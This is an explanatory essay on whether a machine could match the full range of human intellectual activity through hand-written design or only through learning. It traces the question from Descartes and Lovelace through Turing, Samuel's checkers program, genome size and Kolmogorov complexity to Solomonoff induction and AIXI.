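# Can a machine reach every human intellectual capacity by design, or must it learn?

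## What is the objection, and what counts as design?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do with their minds. The field's founders set a broad aim in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which covered language, abstract concepts, problems that only people could then solve, and machines that improve themselves. Some critics object that thought needs a soul, others that machines cannot feel, and others that mathematical logic limits what a machine can prove. A more practical objection is that somebody has to write the program a computer runs, and people do so many different things with their minds that nobody could program them all.

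As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A program does only what its code provides for.
2. Human intellectual activity has no fixed list. People keep inventing new kinds of it.
3. No programmer can provide for what nobody can list.
4. So no program can match the full range of human intellectual activity.

The second premise needs the least defence, since even ordinary conduct is hard to set out as a list of rules. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of traffic lights. A driver stops at red and goes at green, but then a fault shows both at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears impossible to write rules for every eventuality, but he rejected the conclusion that people are therefore not machines.

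The phrase "provides for" is ambiguous. It could mean that the code holds an entry for each thing the program will do. The first premise is then false even of a pocket calculator, which doesn't store a table of every sum people might type in. It could also mean that whatever the program does follows from its code and its input. This is true of every program, but the third premise then seems doubtful, because a programmer can provide for many things without listing them. The objection needs a sense of the phrase that makes both premises true. Descartes, Lovelace and a group of present-day scientists each supply a different one.

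### Descartes's count and Lovelace's orders

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that look like people and copy their actions as closely as practically possible, and he offered two tests for telling them apart from people. The first is conversation. He thought a machine might utter fitting words, such as asking what you want when touched in one place or crying out in pain when touched in another, but could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is whether it can act well across the full range of situations people handle. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, as a clock does in keeping time, but it would fail at others because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, whereas reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion".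 Descartes took such uneven skill as a sign that a machine lacks reason.

Descartes argues that life presents more occasions than any machine could hold arrangements for. The old English translation calls a machine with enough arrangements "morally impossible", while the modern translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* has the weaker-sounding but more accurate "for all practical purposes impossible". Descartes also held that no arrangement of matter could give rise to a rational soul, but his counting argument does not depend on that doctrine. The encyclopedia also cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's conversation test when he wrote his own paper.

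The objection's weak point is its assumption that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. This is roughly true of clocks and the automata Descartes had in mind, but not of the Analytical Engine, the mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century and never completed.

Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) explained how a machine could solve a problem that nobody had solved beforehand, as long as someone knew the steps. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and people had to work out its starting numbers. The Analytical Engine took its instructions from punched cards, like those of a Jacquard loom, which fixed the operations but left the numbers open. Lovelace wrote that the cards made for a formula "include an infinite number of particular cases". In her example of eliminating nine unknowns from ten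 equations, three cards used repeatedly do the work of 330. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in terms its operations could handle.

Lovelace did not doubt the engine's range, so her best-known remark is easy to misread. In a note that opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she says that it originates nothing: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." The limit is on what people know. One set of cards may cover endless cases, but somebody has to have the method first, because the engine will not find one. Descartes's objection was that a machine could not have enough parts. Lovelace's is much harder to dismiss, because adding capacity does not answer it.

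Turing named the remark "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered it, and others have since tried to make it testable. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) recounts a proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues: a machine passes if it produces something by a process it could repeat and its designer cannot explain how. Like Lovelace's remark, the test focuses on what the designer knows. Critics still raise the objection against language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further on tasks and feedback. They say such systems "only replicate patterns", which *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) classes as an assumption of Lovelace's type.

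### The engine block and the coconut

Lovelace's cards leave the programmer a reply to the objection. If a rule covers infinitely many cases, the lack of a finished list need not matter. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) tries to rebut this reply, and is probably the strongest modern form of the objection.

They start from affordances, a psychologist's term for what a thing offers to someone with a goal. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. An engine block can be used as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a surface for cracking coconuts. They claim that the number of such uses is indefinite, meaning that nobody can list them all in advance, and that no use can be deduced from another. Someone who knew everything about using the block as a paperweight could not deduce from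 that that it can also crack coconuts. If they are right, no formula for these uses could be written on a card.

They grant that a program could discover that the block can crack coconuts. It would need to have stored that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But they argue that somebody had to put those properties in. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego, which allows an enormous number of combinations of bricks that join in known ways. Once sticky tape and a cutter are added, nobody can say what the pieces are any longer. They conclude that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can have general intelligence.

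*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) similarly argues that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to pick out what is relevant. Jaeger was still defending the contrast between organisms and AI in July 2026, on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*.

The claim that nobody can list every use of an object in advance is easy to accept. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find new uses for everyday objects, includes a prompt that asks for six uses of a single part of an object, one normal and five for different levels of emergency, with the conditions under which each would fail. Those six are only a sample of the possible uses. But it is doubtful that "no algorithm can find them" follows from "nobody can list the uses in advance". A reader who reported having no technical knowledge of AI questioned this step after reading only the abstract.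 In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the reader asked why a system that learns would need a predefined list at all.

Roli and colleagues answer that learning from examples works only on categories already in place, so a system must already have the categories "raven" and "black" to learn that ravens are black. Much of the dispute depends on whether learning systems are limited to the categories they start with, which is a factual question.

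### Why art, philosophy and technology

People who raise the objection rarely use chess or long division as examples, which have fixed rules and a fixed idea of success. In art, philosophy and technology, a work can change the standard for judging later ones, and it can belong to a kind that did not exist before.

The classic statement for art is the philosopher Morris Weitz's *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956). Theorists had long tried to define art by properties that all artworks share and nothing else has. Weitz held that this is logically hopeless because art keeps expanding into forms that break earlier definitions. For example, a committee listing the arts in 1850 would have left out film because its members could not have known about it.

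Philosophers also change their own methods instead of only answering questions on an existing list. Descartes resolved to accept nothing as true unless it struck him as clearer and more certain than the proofs of the geometers, which set a new standard for good arguments. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a conversation game.

An article in Mises Wire sets out Karl Popper's argument, which bears on technology. The growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, because whoever could predict it would already know it. Likewise, anyone who could completely list the next century's inventions would already have invented them. This supports the second premise about as well as any argument could, but it also applies to people. Engineers cannot list those inventions either, yet they will presumably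 make many of them, so being unable to list something in advance does not prevent someone from producing it.

It is hard to examine a machine on the test cases without fixing the standard first. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* describes Mark Riedl's 2014 revision of the Lovelace test, in which a human judge asks for a work of a certain type that meets certain criteria. A machine that satisfies the judge has shown that it can meet a standard, but not that it can change one. People often need decades to agree that a standard has changed.

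### From designed answers to designed search

"Design" covers several activities, and the objection applies to some of them better than to others.

*Direct programming*, or hand-coding, means that people write a system's knowledge and skills themselves, as explicit rules, facts or procedures. For example, an engineer decided when an ordinary washing machine's drum fills and how long it spins. Turing described the method as asking a person how they do something and translating the answer into a table of instructions.

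A system *learns* when it acquires knowledge and skills from data or experience, through a procedure that changes its internal settings. For example, an email filter gets better at catching junk as its user marks messages. It can learn that invoices from a particular address are fake without anyone programming that rule into it.

In *self-improvement*, the system goes further and changes its own code, training or methods to perform better. A student who notices that rereading her notes helps little and starts testing herself instead has changed how she learns as well as what she knows. Self-improvement is recursive when the improved version makes the next change, as when the student's better sense of what works leads her to an even better method.

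*Open-endedness* belongs to a process that keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can learn from, without a fixed final goal. Cooking over the generations is a homely case. New dishes keep surprising people, and a cook who knows the earlier ones picks up the new ones faster. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the idea exact. Let an observer watch a series of products, and let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The series is novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ that is harder to predict:

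$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more always helps, so that for any $t < t' < T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended series has both properties. A television showing only static lacks novelty, because the viewer soon learns all there is to learn about static. If somebody keeps switching channels at random, there is always something new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer. In another of their examples, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien so expert that none of them is new.

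A programmer could design a chess-playing machine at any of four levels. She could design the answers, as a table giving the best move in every position, if there were room to store it. She could design the skills, as rules for judging a position and a procedure for looking some moves ahead. She could design a learner that starts with only the rules of the game and adjusts its settings as it plays against itself. Or she could design the process that finds the learner, a search that tries many learning programs, keeps those that play best after training, and varies them. Evolution is a natural example of this last kind of process, and it produced brains that can learn chess although it was not directed at chess.

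In direct programming, the programmer specifies the answers or the skills. Self-improvement and open-endedness belong mostly at the far end, where a system takes over part of the search. With each step, the programmer determines less of what the system will end up doing, but even the search needs a way of making variants and a test of which ones are better, and somebody has to choose both. A system that learns is therefore also designed, so design and learning are not fully separate alternatives.

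Descartes's machine, which has a separate arrangement for each action, is at the end of the range where designers supply the answers, and the objection looks right there. Lovelace's cards are designed skills. For a designed learner, and for anything further along the range, the objection needs a claim like Roli and colleagues' that a program can never get beyond the categories it started with.

### Three questions in one

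Disputes about the objection tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a finished design could exist at all. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers", not just those of 1950, that would do well in his conversation game. A program with the full human range could exist even if nobody could find it, just as the best novel of the next century is already among the possible strings of letters, though nobody can pick it out. Such a program could exist unless something about minds puts them beyond any program. If the brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws, a close enough simulation of it would seem to be such a program, so anyone who thinks none could exist has to say what the simulation would miss. Roli and colleagues answer that only living things, which build and maintain themselves, have goals, and that without goals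 nothing can count as an opportunity.

Whether people could write the design depends on their labour and knowledge. Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" concerns this question, and so, more or less, does Descartes's "for all practical purposes", although he was counting parts, not hours of work. Turing guessed that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program for his game if they discarded none of their work, and he thought a quicker method was desirable.

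The remaining question is whether anyone needs to write the finished design. Turing's quicker method was to write a simple program, a child machine, and then teach it. If something like this works, people can get a machine with the abilities even if they can't write the finished design.

Both sides confuse these questions. A critic shows that nobody can write down the rules of painting and concludes that no machine will ever paint anything worth looking at, which treats a no to the second question as if it settled the third. An enthusiast points out that some program must exist for anything a brain can do and concludes that programmers will eventually write it, but a program can exist even if nobody knows how to write it.

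## Must a programmer foresee everything a program will do?

A programmer doesn't have to foresee every result of a program, as Turing knew from programming one of the first electronic computers. Readers can easily take Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine does only what people know how to order it to do to mean that the programmer pictures each result before the machine produces it. If programming worked that way, nobody could write a program for activities that nobody can list.

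### Surprises, laws and constitutions

One version of Lovelace's remark is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises, but he thought their view rested on the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact at once knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know her own code without knowing everything it will do, much as a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning who wins if both sides play perfectly.

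Turing's reply shows that a program can go beyond what its author expected, but not that the result is any good, since a faulty program also surprises its author. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on machine creativity, points out that surprising results are not the same as creative ones.

Turing's traffic-light example, in which no set of rules covers every eventuality, led him to distinguish "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that people can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Most people would readily accept that no complete rules of conduct exist. But to show that people are not machines, a critic would need to show that no complete laws of behaviour exist, and failing to find them after a limited search does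 not show that. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a new number. A short, completely fixed program can therefore look lawless from outside, and the same may be true of a painter. If so, programming a machine to paint like a person would still be difficult, because people could watch painters for a very long time without finding the program.

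Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to settle how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules never change, and that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid only for a time. He invited readers to compare the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain the comparison. Presumably he meant that the Constitution fixes how Congress makes laws, while the laws themselves change. Its drafters wrote nothing about air traffic, yet they set up the procedure by which later Congresses regulated it. In the same way, a programmer can write a fixed procedure for changing a machine's settings without knowing what the settings will become. Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

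### Ten thousand words, twenty at a time

A programmer who wants a machine to produce sentences can store them in a table or write a rule that generates them. Take strings of exactly 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Any of the 10,000 words can go in each of the 20 places, so the number of strings is

$$10{,}000^{20} = (10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}.$$

Nearly all possible strings of twenty words are gibberish. But even if only ten words, on average, could come next at each place, which is surely too few, there would still be $10^{20}$ sentences. Writing them down at one a second would take about three trillion years, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

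Now take two rules of grammar:

1. A sentence can be a name followed by a verb like "sleeps".
2. A sentence can be a name, a verb like "thinks", the word "that", and then another sentence.

The first rule gives "Ann sleeps". The second turns this into "Bob thinks that Ann sleeps", and then into "Carol doubts that Bob thinks that Ann sleeps". Each use of it adds three words, so six uses make a sentence of 20 words, with seven names, six verbs like "thinks" and one verb like "sleeps". With 1,000 names and 100 verbs of each kind, the number of such sentences is

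$$1{,}000^{7} \times 100^{6} \times 100 = 10^{35}.$$

The programmer has written two rules and listed 1,201 words. There is no longest sentence, because she can always apply the second rule again. She knows beforehand that every sentence will be grammatical, even though she has not foreseen the individual sentences and will never read more than a tiny fraction of them.

However, these rules will never produce a question, a line of verse or even "Ann sleeps badly". A program can have an unlimited range of outputs without being able to produce every output, which is roughly what Roli and colleagues meant by comparing a program's world to a box of Lego. Most of the $10^{35}$ sentences would also be pointless to say. A rule that generated sensible replies, not just grammatical ones, would be far harder to write.

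### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine with no such rule. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one side talks sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it looks for a stored conversation that matches everything so far.

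If its programmers did their job properly, Block's machine would respond sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". If it makes a clever pun, for example, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in.

Block's machine does only what its programmers anticipated, so the premise about foresight is true of it. He did not think the same of machines in general. He answered the objection that people could say this of any intelligent machine by arguing that if programmers built in general principles of learning and problem solving, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own. Likewise, a child's intelligence is her own, however much her parents did to produce it.

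A program that passed the Turing test by looking up its replies in a table would need a table too large for anyone to build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated the table's size by assuming that each remark is at most 500 characters long and uses mostly the 10,000 most common words. The person talking to the program could type about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ different things in a single turn. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. With about 50 exchanges in an hour, the table would need more than $10^{17{,}500}$ entries.

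McDermott also shows how quickly a rule shrinks the table. Suppose someone types "My name is Pradeep" and says that a question about it will follow. The table needs a separate set of continuations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that can store the name in a labelled place and fetch it later needs only one set. Programmers use this technique routinely, but McDermott excludes it from his estimate because a machine that uses it no longer stores every conversation.

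The table complicates the objection's second premise. The list of possible hour-long conversations already includes ones about kinds of art that nobody has invented yet, just as the possible strings of letters include the next century's best novel. The programmers' difficulty is telling which conversations are sensible.

McDermott disputes Block's verdict on the machine. He argues that someone with a working computer model of a mind could turn it into the table automatically, by applying rules for transforming programs. He holds that people should then grant the table whatever mental states they would grant the model. If he is right, someone could produce even a table without thinking up its replies, but they would need the model first.

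### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who worked on checkers programs at IBM, had a practical reason to want a program that went beyond his own knowledge. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves, so he could not build a table of perfect play. He also did not know enough about checkers to write down how a master plays.

His program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score:

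$$\text{score} = w_1t_1 + w_2t_2 + \dots + w_{16}t_{16}$$

Each term $t$ measured something about the position, such as how freely one side's pieces could move compared with the other's. Each weight $w$ set how much that feature counted, and whether it counted for or against. The program added a separate term for being ahead in pieces, which Samuel fixed himself because it defined the program's goal. He supplied 38 other terms, and the program used 16 of them at any time.

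The program found the weights by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. If the later score was lower, it gave them less. Alpha moved any feature that repeatedly proved least useful to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed for a whole game and took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won. After three losses, Alpha reset its most important weight to zero, in case it had settled on a style of play that small changes could not improve.

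Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote the program. He described the play in the first seven games of one series as extremely poor, but after 28 games people called the program "a better-than-average player". During those games, two of the terms it used to score positions rose to the top of the list, fell, and came back with their signs reversed, so that the program now counted against a position what it had earlier counted in its favour.

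This is a much better counterexample than Turing's voltages, because the unforeseen result was also good by a standard independent of Samuel's expectations, winning at checkers. The program won a publicised game against Robert Nealey in 1962, but the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that people came to exaggerate this win. After further improvements to the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* still reported that it could not outplay masters. The 1959 version, even after its 28 training games, could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending that a competent player knows how to finish.

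### Wiener against Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used programs like this to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". As evidence, he reported that checkers machines could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, a little longer than Samuel's own figure, and that people who had played them found originality in their tactics.

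Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it too late. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, for example, the factory may make enough unsaleable bottles to bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it. A programmer who cannot foresee what a program will do may therefore be unable to correct it in time.

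Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* four months later. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the same sentence includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel says that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

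Samuel took this side of the argument even though his own program had beaten him at checkers. He and Wiener hardly disagreed about what the program did. Samuel had put in the rules of checkers, the value of a piece, the 38 terms and the procedure for adjusting weights, but not the weights that made it play well, because he didn't know them. "Put in" is as ambiguous as "provides for" was in the objection's first premise. Samuel is right if it covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, but his own program is a counterexample if it covers only what the programmer had in mind.

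Samuel also thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's, and he plainly expected readers to reject both. The second would not have troubled Turing, who had asked who could be sure that their own "original work" was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. If originality works that way in people, then they too produce only what nature and experience have put into them.

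Neither side has an argument that settles the question of practical danger. Samuel did not soften his view, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

### Can the designer explain it?

Programs often surprise their programmers, so a test of originality must require more than surprise. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), were also unhappy with Turing's conversation game, which they thought encouraged tricksters. People who build programs to pass it know they are only trying to fool people. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain, and the process must be repeatable, which rules out a lucky hardware fault.

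Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* argues for this test on the grounds that unanticipated results are common, so what matters is whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. The test sorts the earlier examples sensibly. Turing's voltages fail, because he could go back and find his mistake. So does his Manchester program, which baffled outsiders but not its author. Block's machine fails because somebody wrote down every line it types. Samuel's program presumably fails too, since it printed its leading terms as it ran and he could have traced each change in the weights. A machine that passed would also be hard to square with Lovelace's view, because it is hard to say that people knew how to order a result they cannot explain even afterwards.

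The test is flawed because it measures what the designers don't know. Suppose a machine writes a melody, its designers can't explain how, and it passes. If they worked out the explanation a year later, the machine would then fail, though neither it nor the melody had changed. Lifeboat Foundation's version lets an expert in computer code stand in for the programmer. This handles forgetful or careless programmers, but the result can still change when someone finds an explanation. The test also favors tangled programs over clear ones. Few people would apply it to a human composer, who would still have composed her melody even if neuroscientists could trace every step by which she arrived at it.

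It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. The designers of a learning system may be able to describe exactly how it adjusts its settings, and print out every setting, but not say why it produced one phrase rather than another. According to R&D World, Mark Riedl, who later revised the test, complained that the original had no clear or measurable parameters.

For these reasons the Lovelace test is a poor definition of creativity. It works better as a test of where an answer came from. If the designers can't explain an output, even with time and access to the code, they can't have supplied it themselves.

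### Who finds the rule?

Samuel had to supply the terms, but he did not have to foresee his program's moves or even know which weights were good. He considered letting the program generate its own terms but wrote in 1959 that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do this. He could not program some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he was unable to define them. He came across other terms more or less by accident, and these had little to do with ordinary checkers lore.

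The choice of terms mattered a great deal. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. III* (1983), a draft epilogue to his earlier papers, Samuel recalled that this kind of learning had improved quickly and then levelled off. Even players who were not masters found weaknesses in a later version with a more elaborate scoring scheme, and led the program into positions it played very badly. Expert judgement had reached the program only as "filtered through this programmer". He now thought the program's progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had much merit.

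The objection is therefore wrong about foresight, but a narrower version holds. An author doesn't need to know the outputs if a rule generates them, but someone or something has to find that rule. In the checkers program, a person found the terms and the procedure for adjusting weights, and the program found the weights. Samuel saw no reason in principle why the work had to stay divided this way. In his 1959 list of ideas still worth trying, he suggested getting the program to generate its own terms, perhaps starting from the theories of people who had studied the game.

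## How long would such a program have to be?

Samuel could write down 38 terms for checkers. A program with the full human range would be far longer, and Turing tried to estimate how much longer. He thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play his conversation game satisfactorily. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion digits, while the Manchester computer held about 165,000. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ digits. Turing favoured the low end, and supposed that people use most of that capacity to retain what they have seen.

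He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers could produce a billion in fifty years:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9.$$

The sum works only if nobody takes a day off. At 250 working days a year, the sixty would need about 67 years.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thought that a billion digits was probably too low, but that Turing's estimate of 3,000 working years was not far-fetched for programmers with modern tools. He compared this with teaching a child machine, which would take less than 1% as much labour, since bringing up a child takes some fraction of an adult's time for twenty years. The comparison omits the work of inventing the child machine, and Hall conceded that the field had failed to invent one for half a century.

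Turing's billion was a guess. Biology offers a figure that people can measure.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), only six times Turing's figure.

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome with the wiring of the brain. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes at least $10^{14}$ connections. Recording which neuron a connection leads to takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need

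$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the gap at a factor of a million or more, slightly above what his own figures give. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), from his laboratory, has a factor of 100,000 to a million for the cortex.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list every connection. The list would take less than 60,000 bits, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome has to hold rules for growing the wiring instead. Such rules can be very short, like the two rules of grammar that generate endless sentences. The rule "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, although Zador adds that the result would probably not be very interesting. Engineers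 have copied the idea. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a small "genomic" network that generates the connection strengths of a larger one.

Some inherited rules lead directly to behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Other rules prepare an animal to learn. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the details of each map come from experience. Zador argues that the genome acts as a bottleneck, which may favour generic rules that serve many purposes. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which shows that a larger one was possible, so he suspects that the limit is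 useful.

The genome suggests that the starting point for a human mind doesn't need an impossibly long description. But the full description includes more than the genome's 750 megabytes, because the genome needs a living cell to read it, and *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) stresses that the self-organising process of development also contributes information. This process also produces only a newborn baby, who can't yet paint or do philosophy.

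A critic can reply that evolution found these rules only by an enormous search. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes an estimate by Cotra, an AI forecaster, of how much computation the search took. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as active as a nematode worm's. Together they would have performed about $10^{25}$ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, which she took as about $10^{16}$ seconds, this makes $10^{41}$ operations.

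The true figure could be very different. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of the estimate. Ege Erdil raised it by up to a factor of a million on anthropic grounds, since people can only ask the question on a planet where evolution succeeded, and Earth may have been lucky. Simulating the animals' surroundings would take still more computation. But Marius Hobbhahn argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, so engineers might need much less. Turing had hoped for this too, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it. Nobody knows how much computation that would save. Even if the program is short, finding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

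### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity gives an exact meaning to the question of how long a program has to be. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(q) : U(q) = x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern and the program has to include more or less the whole string.

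Nearly all strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs that are at least $k$ bits shorter. So the fraction of strings that can be shortened by at least $k$ bits is less than $2^{1-k}$. For $k = 10$, that is fewer than one string in 512.

The program's length also depends on what the computer already has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of someone who has memorised *Hamlet* and needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to produce it, while someone who has never seen the play needs the full text. The length of the shortest program for a given output can differ between two universal computers by no more than the length of a program that makes one imitate the other, but this can still be large. The genome's length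 is similarly incomplete as a measure because it leaves out the cell.

No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string. Finding a short program for a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nobody can verify that a string has very high complexity. Turing's billion could therefore be far too high or too low, and even a working program of that length would not rule out a much shorter one.

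### One line for every computable world

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth project, used program length to define a universal method of prediction. A learner that has to predict the next bit in a string treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from, and drops those whose output contradicts what it has seen. Each remaining program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that output 1 next. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. After 01010101, "repeat 01 forever" easily outweighs the longer program "print 01 four times and then only 1s".

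A predictor can be scored by its surprise, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it gave probability $p$ to what happened next. If another predictor has a program 1,000 bits long, the total surprise of Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to exceed that predictor's by no more than about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence gets.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. His agent, AIXI, chooses actions and receives observations and rewards in return. In Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the definition takes one line. In slightly shorter notation, it is:

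$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $e_k$ is what the agent receives in return: an observation and a reward, $r_k$.
- $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are all the actions, and everything the agent receives, from the first step to the last.
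- $q$ is a program that represents a possible world. The condition under the last sum picks out the worlds that would respond to these actions with these observations and rewards.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is Solomonoff's weight for such a world, so simpler worlds count for more.
- The sum in brackets is the total reward from now on.
- Each $\sum$ before the brackets adds up over what the agent might observe and receive, each $\max$ assumes that it will choose the best action at that later step, and $\arg\max$ selects the action to take now.

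AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, given all the computable worlds that fit its experience so far. Its formula contains nothing about chess, language or painting, but it covers any computable world in which an agent could earn rewards for playing chess, using language or painting.

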